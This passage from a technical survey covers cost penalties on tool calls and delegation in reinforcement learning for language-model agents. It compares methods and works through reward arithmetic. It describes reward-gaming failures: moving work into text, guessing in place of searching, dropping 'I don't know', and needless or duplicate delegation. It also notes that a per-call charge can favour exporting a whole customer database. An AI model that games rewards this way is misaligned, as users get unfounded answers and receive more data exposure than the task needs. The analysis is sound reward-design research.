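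Methods that use a fixed reference need more preparation than OTC, which needs only a way to check the answer. Abdelaziz and colleagues need a reference solution for every task, and Ye and colleagues need a successful rollout that another model can shorten.

### Keeping correctness ahead of the charge

When every rollout in a group is correct, GRPO turns small differences in tool calls into large advantages, just as it does with small differences in length. Fang and Sun compute one advantage for correctness and another for calls. They limit the size of the second to 0.99 times the first plus a constant $\eta$, then multiply it by 0.9 and add it to the first.

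Suppose two of four rollouts are correct, one with no calls and one with four. Both start with an advantage of +1 for correctness. If $\eta$ is small, the charge lowers the four-call rollout's advantage to about +0.1, so training still makes that answer more likely. If all four rollouts are correct, the advantage for correctness is zero and the charge can shift each rollout's advantage by at most $0.9\eta$, so a correct answer with many calls can get a negative advantage, but only a small one.

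*Act Wisely* (Yan et al., 2026) also separates the two objectives, so that the agent learns to solve tasks before it learns to rely less on tools. The resulting model, Metis, reportedly makes orders of magnitude fewer tool calls and reasons more accurately. The order matters because an agent that has seldom used a tool has had little chance to learn when the tool helps. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training may teach a model to avoid tools altogether.

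### Calls saved and accuracy kept

In the table, the first figure for OTC, AdaTIR and LightSearcher comes from a model trained by reinforcement learning without the charge. For CARE-PO, it comes from the model before any of this training. Natural Questions consists of real users' questions, while HotpotQA's questions require facts from several documents. The LightSearcher rows give F1 scores instead of the share of correct answers.

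| Method | Test and model | Calls per question | Accuracy or F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTC with PPO | Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 3.28 → 1.04 (−68%) | 44.9% → 44.6% |
| OTC with PPO | Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-3B | 1.74 → 1.01 (−42%) | 40.3% → 35.5% |
| OTC with GRPO | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.11 → 1.01 (−52%) | 34.1% → 36.6% |
| OTC with GRPO | AIME 2024 with code, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 2.1 → 0.7 (−67%) | 36.7% → 36.7% |
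| AdaTIR | GSM8K with code, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 → 0.02 (−98%) | 91.0% → 92.8% |
| AdaTIR | AIME 2024 with code, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.02 → 1.45 (−28%) | 33.8% → 37.1% |
| LightSearcher's charge alone | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.16 → 1.03 (−52%) | 51.3 → 49.3 |
| LightSearcher's charge with written advice | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.06 → 1.62 (−21%) | 54.5 → 54.1 |
| CARE-PO, low effort | GAIA, Qwen3.5-9B | 8.26 → 3.42 (−59%) | 40.2% → 39.8% |
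| CARE-PO, high effort | GAIA, Qwen3.5-9B | 8.26 → 4.44 (−46%) | 40.2% → 43.8% |
| CARE-PO, low effort | GAIA, Qwen3.5-27B | 10.66 → 5.20 (−51%) | 51.3% → 57.4% |
| CARE-PO, high effort | GAIA, Qwen3.5-27B | 10.66 → 6.12 (−43%) | 51.3% → 54.7% |
| Slack budget | τ²-bench, four models | – | up 3.5 to 6.8 points |

OTC's largest cut in tool calls, 68%, comes from a version trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that doesn't compare rollouts in groups. This version lowers the reward for every call and keeps no record of the fewest calls. With it, the 3B model lost almost five points on Natural Questions, although *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, describes OTC as cutting redundant calls without sacrificing correctness. The same model gained four points with GRPO.

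The prompt may explain some of the drop in tool calls on search tasks. Wang and colleagues changed the prompt of Search-R1, the baseline for OTC, to tell the model to search only when necessary. They did not change the prompt in the code experiments, where calls still fell by half or more and accuracy changed by at most one problem in 30.

Wang and colleagues also report "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls. On AIME 2024, the 7B model's productivity rose by 199%, although the model solved no more problems. The measure grows without limit as calls approach zero, so it can be high even when accuracy has dropped.

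AdaTIR saved far more calls on grade-school problems than on competition problems, as its designers intended. Its lead over OTC is less certain because AdaTIR was limited to one call per problem and OTC to three. In Fang and Sun's comparison on a 1.5B model, AdaTIR scored 33.3% on AIME 2024 with 0.5 calls per problem, and OTC scored 20.0% with 1.1. ToRL, the uncharged model in the comparison, also did better with the lower limit, scoring 26.7% against 23.3%. But *ToRL* (2025), the paper that introduced it, found that raising the limit from one to two increased average accuracy by about 2%.

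LightSearcher's ablation tests a charge for searches with and without advice in the prompt. A language model writes the advice during training by comparing good and bad rollouts, and an example of a successful rollout is added with it. Without the advice and example, the charge halved the number of searches and lowered F1 by 2.0 points. With them, it reduced searches by only 21% but lowered F1 by just 0.4 points. The advice seems to have kept the model from skipping necessary searches.

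CARE-PO's results are harder to attribute to its charge, because Ye and colleagues don't compare it with reinforcement learning that rewards correctness alone. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from the training itself rather than the charge. On the 9B model at low effort, more than half of the reduction in calls came from rollouts that had previously reached the limit of 20 calls and had almost all ended in wrong answers. Calls also fell by 57.5% on 37 questions that the model got right in every run before and after training.

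High effort used more calls than low effort at all three model sizes but was more accurate only at 9B. At 27B, high effort scored 54.7% and low effort 57.4%. At 4B the two were equal. On four other sets of questions, most of which need only two facts, the 9B model lost accuracy at both settings. On one of these, 2WikiMultihopQA, low effort reduced success from 75.8% to 63.2%.

The evidence on drift is also indirect. At 27B, the model trained with Ye and colleagues' own version of OTC stopped making calls late in training, while the model trained with CARE-PO kept making them. But CARE-PO also gives credit for evidence and adds a successful solution to each group of rollouts, and no experiment changed only the reference. On GAIA at 9B, the OTC model scored 40.6% with 5.01 calls, not far from CARE-PO's results.

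Abdelaziz and colleagues emphasize benchmark scores, and their gains come from the whole training method. They report that removing the adaptive budget lowered scores on three benchmarks by a combined total of about nine points. All four models improved on τ²-bench, which tests agents in conversations with users.

### When work moves into text or larger calls

If tool calls reduce the reward and text doesn't, a model can get a higher reward by doing the same work in text. With a charge of 0.1 per call, doing ten multiplications in ten separate code runs reduces the reward by 1.0. The model could put all ten into one program and lose 0.1, or work them out in writing and lose nothing. The written version may take hundreds of tokens and use more computing time than the program would have. In search, a model can combine several short queries into one detailed query, or plan for longer before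 its first search.

Wang and colleagues show both kinds of substitution on one question. The PPO version of OTC wrote a more informative query, while the GRPO version relied on the model's own reasoning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar trade-off between styles of agent. Agents that thought longer between calls made fewer calls, over 70% of which succeeded, while agents that thought briefly made more calls, which failed more often.

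AdaTIR gives the clearest sign of a model replacing code with written reasoning. With tools switched off, the AdaTIR model scored 4.8 points higher on AIME 2024 than the model trained without the charge, apparently because it had learned to do in writing some of what the other model did in code. Fewer tool calls don't necessarily mean less compute, because running a short program can take less compute than generating the reasoning that replaces it.

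Total costs fell in the search experiments that measured them. Ye and colleagues counted tokens on GAIA with the 9B model:

| Model | Calls | Tokens written | Tokens returned by tools | Context processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.26 | 1,910 | 13,100 | 104,400 |
| OTC | 5.01 | 1,410 | 8,900 | 53,200 |
| CARE-PO, high effort | 4.44 | 1,240 | 8,110 | 45,300 |
| CARE-PO, low effort | 3.42 | 1,040 | 6,540 | 34,600 |

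These figures show only slight signs of substitution. At low effort, the model wrote about 236 tokens per step, up from 210, and each call returned about 1,900 tokens, up from 1,600. Longer reasoning and broader queries would have this effect, but so would removing calls that returned little. The model processed 67% less context, a larger drop than in the number of calls, because it also didn't have to reread the results it no longer fetched.

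The saving was possible because most of the removed calls were unnecessary and did not need replacing. Another language model judged that 58% of them repeated earlier calls, 20% added no new information and 21% were necessary. If a charge removes more of the necessary calls, the model being trained will have to replace them with reasoning or do without the information.

LightSearcher made 39.6% fewer searches than ReSearch, an earlier search agent, and used 21.2% fewer tokens and 48.6% less time. It therefore used roughly 30% more tokens per search. Longer reasoning may explain some of that increase, but searching less would also raise the figure by itself, because the question and final answer take tokens however often the agent searches.

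A developer can discourage substitution by charging for text as well as calls, at rates close to their actual costs. But a charge per call still gives the agent a reason to make each call larger. Suppose an agent needs three customers' records. It could request them one at a time and be charged for three calls, or export the whole customer database and be charged for one. The charge favors the export, even though it gives the agent access to far more data than the task needs.

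## When a charge makes a model guess instead of look

A model can also avoid the charge for a tool call by answering without the information the call would have returned. This is harmless if the model already knows the answer, but otherwise the charge has made it guess instead of search. Whether the charge has this effect depends on how much the search would have helped.

### The charge at which a guess wins

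Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.6 if it guesses and 0.9 if it searches once first. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and a flat charge of $c$ per search, the average reward is 0.6 for guessing and $0.9 - c$ for searching. Searching has the higher average reward when $c$ is below 0.3. At a charge of 0.4, its average reward is only 0.5, so training favors guessing, which raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers the share of right answers from 90% to 60%.

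If the charge applies only to right answers, searching earns $0.9(1 - c)$, which beats 0.6 as long as the charge is below one third. In general, if a guess is right with probability $p_g$ and a searched answer with probability $p_s$, the model should search when

$$c < p_s - p_g \ \text{(flat)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad c < 1 - \frac{p_g}{p_s} \ \text{(gated)}$$

The two thresholds differ most on hard questions. If a search raises the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.35, the flat threshold is still 0.30, but the gated one is 0.86, because most searches on such a question end in wrong answers and are not charged.

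The difference $p_s - p_g$ is the value of the information, measured in reward. It doesn't account for how much a mistake would harm the user. A charge of 0.1 rules out a search that would raise accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95. That is sensible for a trivia question but dangerous when the user is asking about a drug dose.

These thresholds assume that training follows the average reward, and GRPO doesn't quite do that. Suppose guesses at a question are right 95% of the time and searching always gives the right answer, so searching raises the average reward by 0.05 before a charge of 0.01. Suppose also that four of eight rollouts guess and four search. In 81% of such groups, all eight answers are right, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the searches an advantage of −1. In most of the other groups, one guess is wrong, and the searches have an advantage of only about +0.4. Their average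 advantage is about −0.7, so GRPO makes searching less likely even though the charge is only a fifth of the gain from searching.

### Why "I don't know" loses

With a 0/1 reward, "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward. A charge for searching doesn't change this. If the model hasn't searched, the charge applies to neither response, and if it has already searched and found nothing, a flat charge lowers the reward for both equally.

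A developer can change this by rewarding abstention. If "I don't know" earns 0.7 in the example above, it beats a guess, which earns 0.6. At a charge of 0.4 a search earns only 0.5, so the model abstains, while at a charge of 0.1 a search earns 0.8, so the model searches. The risk is that the model can earn 0.7 on any question without effort. If a search would give the right answer 75% of the time at a charge of 0.1, it would earn 0.65 on average, and the model would do better to abstain.

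Penalizing errors raises the charge at which guessing beats searching. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −1, the guess earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the searched answer earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 before the charge. The flat threshold doubles to 0.6, so a charge of 0.4 no longer prevents the search. Abstaining also now beats a guess with less than an even chance of being right, as with the unfinished answers discussed earlier.

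Models can stop admitting ignorance even when training doesn't charge for tool use. *BAPO* (2026) reports that search agents trained by reinforcement learning almost never say "I don't know", even when their evidence is insufficient. Training made them more accurate on complex questions but significantly less aware of what they couldn't answer. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) cites earlier work in which 0/1 rewards encouraged guessing and so damaged calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

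Few studies directly measure calibration, false confidence or abstention before and after a charge for tools. The comparison in *BAPO* covers reinforcement learning as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of a charge. A direct test would train two copies of a model that differ only in the charge, then compare their stated confidence and how often they abstain on the questions where only the charged copy had stopped searching.

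### Charging for translation

The most detailed test of how a charge affects necessary calls is *Translate-R1* (Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-4B on tasks in 22 languages and let it send text to a much larger model for translation, up to twice per response. Qwen3-4B handles French well and Hausa badly, so how much a translation helps depends heavily on the language.

They compared four ways of charging:

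- The flat penalty subtracts 0.1 from the reward for each call, whether or not the answer is right.
- OTC, described earlier, favors right answers that use few calls.
- The ungated group penalty compares the right answers in a group, adding to the reward of those with fewer calls and subtracting the same total from those with more.
- The gated version applies that group penalty only when at least 6 of the 8 rollouts are right without translation and at least one other right answer used it.

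The table gives scores on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The figures in brackets show tool use, apparently as a share of the two calls allowed. The "low" group contains 12 languages, including Hausa, Somali and Zulu. The "very low" group contains Bambara, Ewe, Lingala and Twi, which have the fewest speakers online. The two invented languages replace every English word with nonsense syllables.

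| Task and languages | Before training | No charge | Flat | OTC | Ungated group | Gated group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, high | 64.3 (1%) | 64.3 (88%) | 65.7 (1%) | 66.0 (2%) | 67.7 (1%) | 65.3 (27%) |
| Math, low | 30.1 (7%) | 62.8 (93%) | 51.5 (28%) | 42.2 (23%) | 49.2 (27%) | 61.2 (56%) |
| Math, very low | 41.2 (6%) | 61.7 (91%) | 52.5 (21%) | 51.5 (16%) | 53.0 (17%) | 62.3 (51%) |
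| Math, invented | 28.0 (43%) | 56.0 (95%) | 49.0 (46%) | 42.0 (55%) | 48.0 (47%) | 54.0 (64%) |
| Questions, high | 82.3 (0%) | 82.3 (77%) | 82.0 (0%) | 82.7 (0%) | 81.3 (0%) | 80.7 (20%) |
| Questions, low | 49.3 (1%) | 76.0 (66%) | 48.7 (1%) | 50.2 (2%) | 51.3 (2%) | 74.5 (48%) |
| Questions, very low | 50.0 (1%) | 66.0 (63%) | 54.5 (1%) | 58.5 (2%) | 57.5 (1%) | 64.5 (47%) |

Without a charge, the model learned to translate almost everything, including French and Chinese, where translation didn't help. The three ungated charges removed that waste, but on multiple-choice questions in the low group they also removed nearly all the benefit of the translator. Models trained with those charges scored 48.7 to 51.3 on these questions, while a model that Jayarao and colleagues trained without a translator scored 54.0.

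Jayarao and colleagues blame correct answers that the model reaches by guessing. A random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, so if four of eight rollouts guess, at least one of those guesses will be right in 68% of groups. The penalty then lowers the reward of the rollouts that translated, as though the lucky guess had shown translation to be unnecessary. The next groups contain more guesses, which produce more lucky answers, and the model translates less and less.

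The gate means that the charge rarely applies when the model is guessing. Suppose seven rollouts answer without translating, and the eighth translates and is right. The charge then applies only if at least six of the seven untranslated answers are also right. The chance of that is about 0.1% if each is a one-in-four guess, and 85% if the model understands the language and is right 90% of the time. A looser gate of 4 in 8 worked less well. At the same point in training, average tool use on mathematics and multiple-choice questions in the low, very low and invented groups was 29.9% with the looser gate and 41.6% with the stricter one.

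The simple threshold doesn't explain the failures. On questions in the low group, translation raised the score by about 27 points and took roughly 1.3 calls, so the gain was about twice the 0.13 that the flat penalty would subtract. The ungated methods also settled at the same low level of tool use for every charge tested from 0.05 to 0.3. That is roughly what one would expect if training divides by the standard deviation, as GSPO, the method used here, normally does. The starting model's behavior probably matters too. It hardly ever translated these questions before training, so early groups held few successful translations to learn from, and a charge reduced the reward for those few.

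Across all five kinds of task, which also included summarization, translation and writing under constraints, the gated model matched the uncharged model's average score with 66% of its tool use. The pattern held for nine languages that were not in the training data. On multiple-choice questions in the low-resource languages of that group, the gated model scored 73.7, compared with 44.7 under the flat penalty and 47.0 under OTC. The gated model also led in weak languages on Global MMLU, a benchmark built by other researchers, with 61.5 compared with 41.9 under the flat penalty and 41.2 under OTC.

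The gate allows a charge only when at least six of the eight rollouts skip the tool, so a model that already translated everything would never be charged. This experiment couldn't reveal that limitation because the gate worked on a model that began by translating almost nothing.

### Avoidance and collapse, with and without a charge

In Ye and colleagues' version of OTC, the 27B model almost stopped calling tools, making only 0.01 calls per rollout after 300 steps. The 9B and 4B models kept calling them, but the charge still lowered the 4B model's success rate on some benchmarks. On GAIA's long research tasks, the 4B model halved its calls and its success rate stayed at about 28%. On HotpotQA, however, its calls fell from 2.89 to 0.77 per question and its success rate fell from 45.2% to 30.6%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, its success rate fell from 66.0% to 52.0%.

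Most of these questions need two facts, so the model can drop few calls before it has to guess. The drop in score doesn't seem to come from the training itself, because the 4B model trained with CARE-PO, which also penalizes missing evidence, scored 44.8% on HotpotQA with an average of 1.25 calls.

In a discussion of OTC, *Learning When Not to Act* warns about strong early penalties but gives no measurements to support the warning. Its experiments show that a very large penalty lowers accuracy, and that the size of the penalty made little difference in the first 25 steps. However, its method reduces the penalty on questions with few right answers. At the standard setting, two extra calls reduce the reward for a right answer by 22% if 4 of 16 rollouts are right, and by 76% if 14 are right. The early result is therefore weak evidence about a uniform charge applied from the start.

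A model can also fail to use tools when training doesn't charge for them. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026), Kang, Diao and colleagues studied models that answer questions about images and can run code, search the web or zoom in. Throughout GRPO training with no charge, only 20% to 35% of rollouts used a tool. On about 40% of the questions where some rollouts used a tool, all of those rollouts failed. The rollouts without tools all failed on about 25%.

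Group comparison then discourages tool use when, for example, two rollouts write faulty code and fail while three others reach the answer by reasoning alone. If every rollout fails, the model doesn't learn how to make a better call.

When Kang and colleagues applied GRPO directly to a 4B model, the share of test attempts that used a tool dropped from 64.9% to 37.5%. On MMSearch, whose questions depend on recent web pages, it dropped from 95.7% to 63.0%, and accuracy fell from 37.8% to 23.8%. In the 2B model, tool use rose slightly. The 4B run had no charge for tool calls, but if it had, a researcher might well have blamed the charge for the drop.

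Measuring the effect of a charge requires a comparison run without one. *Translate-R1* includes such a run, and Kang and colleagues did one for their 8B model. Adding a tool penalty lowered that model's average accuracy on four tests from 51.9% to 46.0%. Its accuracy on VisualProbe, where the answer depends on a small detail of a large image, fell from 40.1% to 30.4%. A bonus for using tools also lowered the average, to 50.8%, presumably because it rewarded calls whether or not they helped.

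### When fewer searches give better answers

In some experiments a charge improved accuracy. *Learning When Not to Act* reports that removing the charge from its method raised calls on HotpotQA from 1.99 to 3.49 per question and lowered the F1 score from 54.1 to 51.2. This suggests that not every search added useful evidence.

Extra searching can hurt. A search can return irrelevant or false pages, and the model may trust them over what it already knew. An agent can also repeat a search until it runs out of calls. Ye and colleagues had a language model examine 221 attempts at GAIA and judged that 68% of the calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence. Calls that returned nothing new were the most common waste but did the least harm, while repeated calls were more often associated with wrong answers.

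Searching can also make a model less likely to abstain when a question has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% on average but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones by 12.8%. The effect was strongest on questions that left out necessary context, where models kept searching for evidence that couldn't exist. A charge that ended the search sooner might help on such questions if the model then abstained, but a 0/1 reward would give it no incentive to do so.

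The effect of a charge depends on which calls it removes. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a uniform penalty can suppress necessary searches along with avoidable ones. It reduces the reward only when the model searches on a question labeled as needing no search. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) do not charge at all. They train a model to answer both with and without search, sample its unaided answers to find which questions it can already solve, and then reward it for correctly predicting whether it needs to search.

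### What a lower call count can hide

Lin and colleagues tested Search-R1, an agent trained without a charge, and found that it searched for every question, although it could have answered 27.6% of them from memory. Suppose two charged versions of such an agent each skip 28 searches in 100 questions. One skips the search on the 28 questions it can answer unaided, while the other skips 28 at random, including about 20 that it can't answer unaided. Only the first has learned when to search, although both make 72 searches.

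Accuracy may not separate them clearly either. Search-R1 answered 39.4% of questions correctly. If that includes every question it could have answered correctly from memory, searching produced right answers to only about 12 of the other 72 in every 100, or one in six. The careless agent would then lose about three right answers in 100, which a paper might report as a small loss for 28% fewer calls. Yet it would have answered 20 of those 100 questions with no basis, and a user could not tell which ones.

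Lin and colleagues therefore score the decision to search by whether the model's unaided answer is right. This is better than counting calls, but it judges searches in hindsight. A model that is 60% sure of an answer acts sensibly if it searches to check, yet the search is scored as unnecessary whenever the first answer was right. A model that skips the same search and happens to be right gets full credit. As with call counts, some of the apparent restraint on this measure comes from models that have stopped checking and been lucky.

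## Cost terms for models that direct other models

A language model called as a tool can return a finished answer, whereas a search engine returns pages and a code interpreter returns a program's output. An orchestrator can therefore hand over all of its work. It has to decide whether to answer alone, call a larger model, or start several subagents. If it starts subagents, it also has to decide how many, which model each one runs on, and which ones must wait for another's results.

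The options open to a model that directs other models can differ in price more than a hundredfold, so it matters what the developer charges for. Suppose a large model answers in 500 tokens and a small one needs 2,000. A charge per token favors the large model, even if each of its tokens costs fifty times as much. Charging for the money spent corrects this. A charge for elapsed time favors running subagents in parallel, and a charge for each agent discourages using them.

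Training usually changes only the orchestrator and leaves the models it calls unchanged. If a subagent writes more than it needs to, the orchestrator loses reward. The orchestrator can learn to give a narrower instruction, choose another model or skip the call.

### Paying for a larger model

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *xRouter*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer questions itself or send them to any of twelve other models, including three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. The reward was

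$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\,(K - \lambda C)$$

where $C$ is the total cost of the calls, $K$ is a bonus for success and $\lambda$ sets the price. A failed attempt earns nothing, whatever it cost. Because the training method, DAPO, rescales rewards within each group as GRPO does, only the ratio of $K$ to $\lambda$ matters.

The next table gives a worked example for an invented question, with $K = 1$ and costs in cents. For the last row, we assume that the router can recognize a wrong answer and that the expensive model solves every question the cheap one solves.

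| Route | Chance of success | Cost | Average reward, λ = 0.02 | Average reward, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | 60% | 1 cent | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Expensive model | 90% | 10 cents | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Cheap model, then the expensive one if needed | 90% | 1 or 11 cents | 0.82 | 0.71 |

If the router can make only one call, it should choose the expensive model at the lower price and the cheap model at the higher price. As with gated charges for searches, the price discourages calls to the expensive model less on harder questions, because more of those calls fail and failed calls carry no charge.

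The developer also has to keep the cost of every useful route below $K/\lambda$, or a right answer would earn no more than a wrong one.

Qian and colleagues tested different models as the router on five sets of mathematics problems and three of programming problems. The table shows the average of the eight results.

| Router | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 39.0% | 0.94 cents |
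| xRouter, λ = 1 | 71.4% | 0.69 cents |
| xRouter, λ = 2 | 72.6% | 0.58 cents |
| xRouter, λ = 3 | 71.1% | 0.65 cents |
| GPT-5-nano, untrained | 71.1% | 0.31 cents |
| GPT-5, untrained | 74.5% | 2.73 cents |

Training nearly doubled the small model's accuracy and cut its spending by more than a third. It's less clear that the trained router is needed, since GPT-5-nano did the same job without any training for it and came within two points of the best xRouter at about half the cost. Qian and colleagues also compared xRouter with single models on six other tests. GPT-5-mini alone beat the $\lambda = 2$ router on five of them at about the same cost or less. The exception was LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where the router scored 67.7% and GPT-5-mini 28.3%. GPT-5 scored only 17.6% on that test, low enough to suggest a problem with the test setup.

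Raising the cost penalty $\lambda$ didn't reliably reduce spending. The $\lambda = 3$ router cost more than the $\lambda = 2$ router on six of the eight tests. Qian and colleagues suggest that an extreme penalty hurts accuracy, and that spending then changes unpredictably as training pushes accuracy back up. Dividing by the standard deviation may also contribute, because it cancels $\lambda$ whenever every rollout in a group is correct.

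The trained router spread its calls over as many as seven models on some tests, but it settled into a single strategy of reading the question, picking a model and formatting the reply. Qian and colleagues had hoped it would switch models after a poor result or refine an answer across several models, as in the last row of the worked example. They blame the limited exploration of reinforcement learning. But they had also disabled simultaneous calls to several models and chains of calls, to limit time and cost, so the router had little opportunity to discover such strategies.

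NVIDIA's *ToolOrchestra* (2025) also trains a small model to direct larger models and other tools. Its reward covers correctness, efficiency and the user's preferences about which tools to use. Preferences matter because a user may reject the cheapest route for reasons that its price doesn't reflect. For instance, a hospital might want a slower model on its own servers to keep patients' records away from outside companies.

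### Elapsed time against total work

Kimi K2.5 (2026), a later model from Moonshot AI, can run many subagents in parallel. Moonshot trained its orchestrator with Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning, which measures cost as the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step must wait for the one before. If three subagents work at the same time, only the slowest adds to the cost.

Suppose a research task takes one agent 40 steps. An orchestrator could divide it among four subagents that take 10 steps each, and use 4 steps of its own to plan and combine the results. It could also start eight more subagents that repeat the same work. The table gives the charge for each plan when each step is charged at 0.01. The charge in the last column is 0.002 for every step plus 0.01 for each step on the longest chain.

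| Plan | Total steps | Longest chain | Charge on total | Charge on longest chain | Combined charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 40 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Four subagents | 44 | 14 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Four subagents and eight duplicates | 124 | 14 | 1.24 | 0.14 | 0.39 |

A charge on total steps is lowest when the model works alone, because dividing the task adds a little overhead. A charge on the longest chain favors dividing the task, which suits a user in a hurry, but it doesn't penalize the eight duplicates, even though they nearly triple the computing. The combined charge favors four subagents and still discourages the duplicates.

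If an orchestrator is charged only for elapsed time, starting more agents adds nothing to the charge as long as none of them is the last to finish. Training therefore favors starting duplicate agents if they raise the chance of success even slightly, for example because one of them catches an error.

### Never delegating, and delegating for show

An orchestrator that has never had subagents will use them badly at first. Suppose it solves 50% of tasks alone and 40% when it delegates, because its instructions to subagents are vague. GRPO then makes delegation less likely, and the model may stop delegating before it has learned to write better instructions. A charge for each subagent would make delegation decline faster.

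Qian and colleagues saw something similar when they tried Qwen3-4B as the router. It kept reasoning at length instead of calling other models, and training hardly changed this. They attribute this behavior to the model's earlier training.

To fix this, Moonshot rewarded the orchestrator for starting subagents and phased the reward out during training. In the example, a bonus of 0.2 would raise the average reward for delegating from 0.4 to 0.6, above the 0.5 for working alone. The model would then keep delegating long enough to improve. Once it solves 70% of tasks with subagents, delegating earns more than working alone even without the bonus.

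If the bonus stayed, the model could collect it by delegating needlessly. On an easy task that it always solves alone, it would earn 1.2 by starting a useless subagent and 1.0 by simply answering. Fading the bonus removes this incentive, but not necessarily a habit the model has already formed. A useless subagent that finishes early doesn't lengthen the longest chain, so both plans earn the same reward once the bonus is gone. A small charge on total work would give answering alone the higher reward.

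Models can delegate too much even without a bonus for delegating. When Qian and colleagues used untrained Qwen models as routers, the models sent more than 75% of their calls to GPT-5, one of the more expensive choices. Qian and colleagues added small talk and simple factual questions to their own training data so that the router would encounter cases it could safely handle alone.

### Three designs from 2026

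Three later systems charge for different things and treat failed attempts differently.

| Design | What it charges for | If the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Uno-Orchestra | Money spent on calls to other models | No charge |
| E³-Orch | Tokens written by the models it calls, weighted by price | The same charge |
| COLLATOR | Tokens read and written by those models, weighted by capacity, plus agents, links and depth | A smaller bonus for saving tokens, and the same charge for agents, links and depth |

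*Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to divide tasks and assign the parts to nine commercial models. A right answer earns $1 - 0.1\hat{c}$, where $\hat{c}$ runs from 0 for a cheap attempt to 1 for an expensive one, so the most expensive right answer earns 0.9. A wrong answer can earn up to 0.1 for a properly formed plan.

In a comparison by Cui and colleagues, Uno-Orchestra averaged 77.0% on 13 tests at about 10 cents per query. The best rival system, AgentOrchestra, averaged about 66% at $1.21, followed by xRouter with about 53% at 25 cents and ToolOrchestra with about 44% at 81 cents. The rivals' figures should be read with caution, because xRouter scored 76.4% on MATH-500 in Cui and colleagues' setup, while Qian and colleagues had reported 91% to 94% with a different set of models to call.

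It is hard to tell how much of Uno-Orchestra's saving comes from the charge. Accuracy rose from 48.1% before training to 74.5% after ordinary GRPO, but the cost only fell from 18 cents to 16. The cost fell to 10 cents with a method that gives separate credit to each turn of the conversation, and the charge was in place both before and after that change.

Cui and colleagues normally hide the models' names behind labels such as "worker 1", which they reshuffle for every task, so that the orchestrator has to learn what each model can do by using it. When they showed the GRPO version the real names, accuracy rose by less than one point in each subject area, while the cost rose from 16 cents to 82. They conclude that the orchestrator uses a well-known name as a shortcut.

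The charge should have discouraged a fivefold increase in cost that brought so little benefit. It may have failed because $\hat{c}$ compares each attempt with recent ones. If the cost of every attempt rises, the scale rises too, and the average charge stays about the same. Relative length penalties have the same property, but with them the drift is toward ever shorter answers.

*E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a charge changes how a model delegates, because it tests removing the charge while keeping everything else the same. The orchestrator sets one intermediate goal at a time, divides it into steps and assigns each step to another model, called an executor. During training, the program goes back to a decision, samples alternatives from the same point and compares what each one leads to. A decision gets a positive cost reward if the work that follows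 it has a lower cost than the average for its alternatives.

| Tasks | Accuracy with the charge | Without | Weighted tokens with the charge | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 52.3% | 50.6% | 6,200 | 11,300 |
| Household and shopping simulations | 66.5% | 65.1% | 3,300 | 5,700 |
| Research questions | 14.2% | 13.5% | 10,400 | 12,900 |

The charge cut token use substantially, and accuracy was slightly higher with it on all three kinds of task. How the charge enters the reward seems to matter. Liu and colleagues normalize the rewards for success and for cost separately, then give cost a tenth of the weight. Adding the two rewards before normalizing, as most methods in earlier sections do, kept most of the saving but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.0 points.

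The orchestrator also learned to use the cheaper executor selectively. That executor's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on MATH500 and fell from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. In the configuration printed in the paper, however, both executors are the same model, and the more expensive one has a context window twice as large. The prompt also includes instructions to assign each step to the cheapest model that can do it and to prefer steps that can run in parallel. The orchestrator therefore limits spending partly because it is instructed to, which may also be why it runs 17% to 40% of calls in parallel, since the reward has no term for elapsed time.

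E³-Orch's charge leaves out the orchestrator's own text and everything the executors read. An orchestrator could lower the charge by reasoning more in its plans, or by giving an executor a long text and asking for a one-line reply. Liu and colleagues don't report whether it did either.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLATOR*, count what the other models read as well as what they write. Their orchestrator writes a complete plan before any work begins, and the reward for a valid plan is

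$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{tok}} B - \lambda_{\text{str}}\,(\omega_V V + \omega_E E + \omega_H H)$$

Here $B$ is a bonus for using few tokens, $V$ is the number of agents, $E$ is the number of links that pass one agent's output to another, and $H$ is the plan's depth, the length of its longest chain of agents. A plan in which three agents work in parallel and report to a fourth has four agents and three links. A plan with four agents in a row has the same number of each but is deeper, so its charge is higher. COLLATOR therefore charges for something close to elapsed time as well as for total work and the number of agents.

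Token use rose during reinforcement learning despite these charges. The table compares the final orchestrator with the earlier version that had only been trained to imitate example plans.

| Test | Accuracy | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 72.9% → 84.3% | 1,951 → 2,148 |
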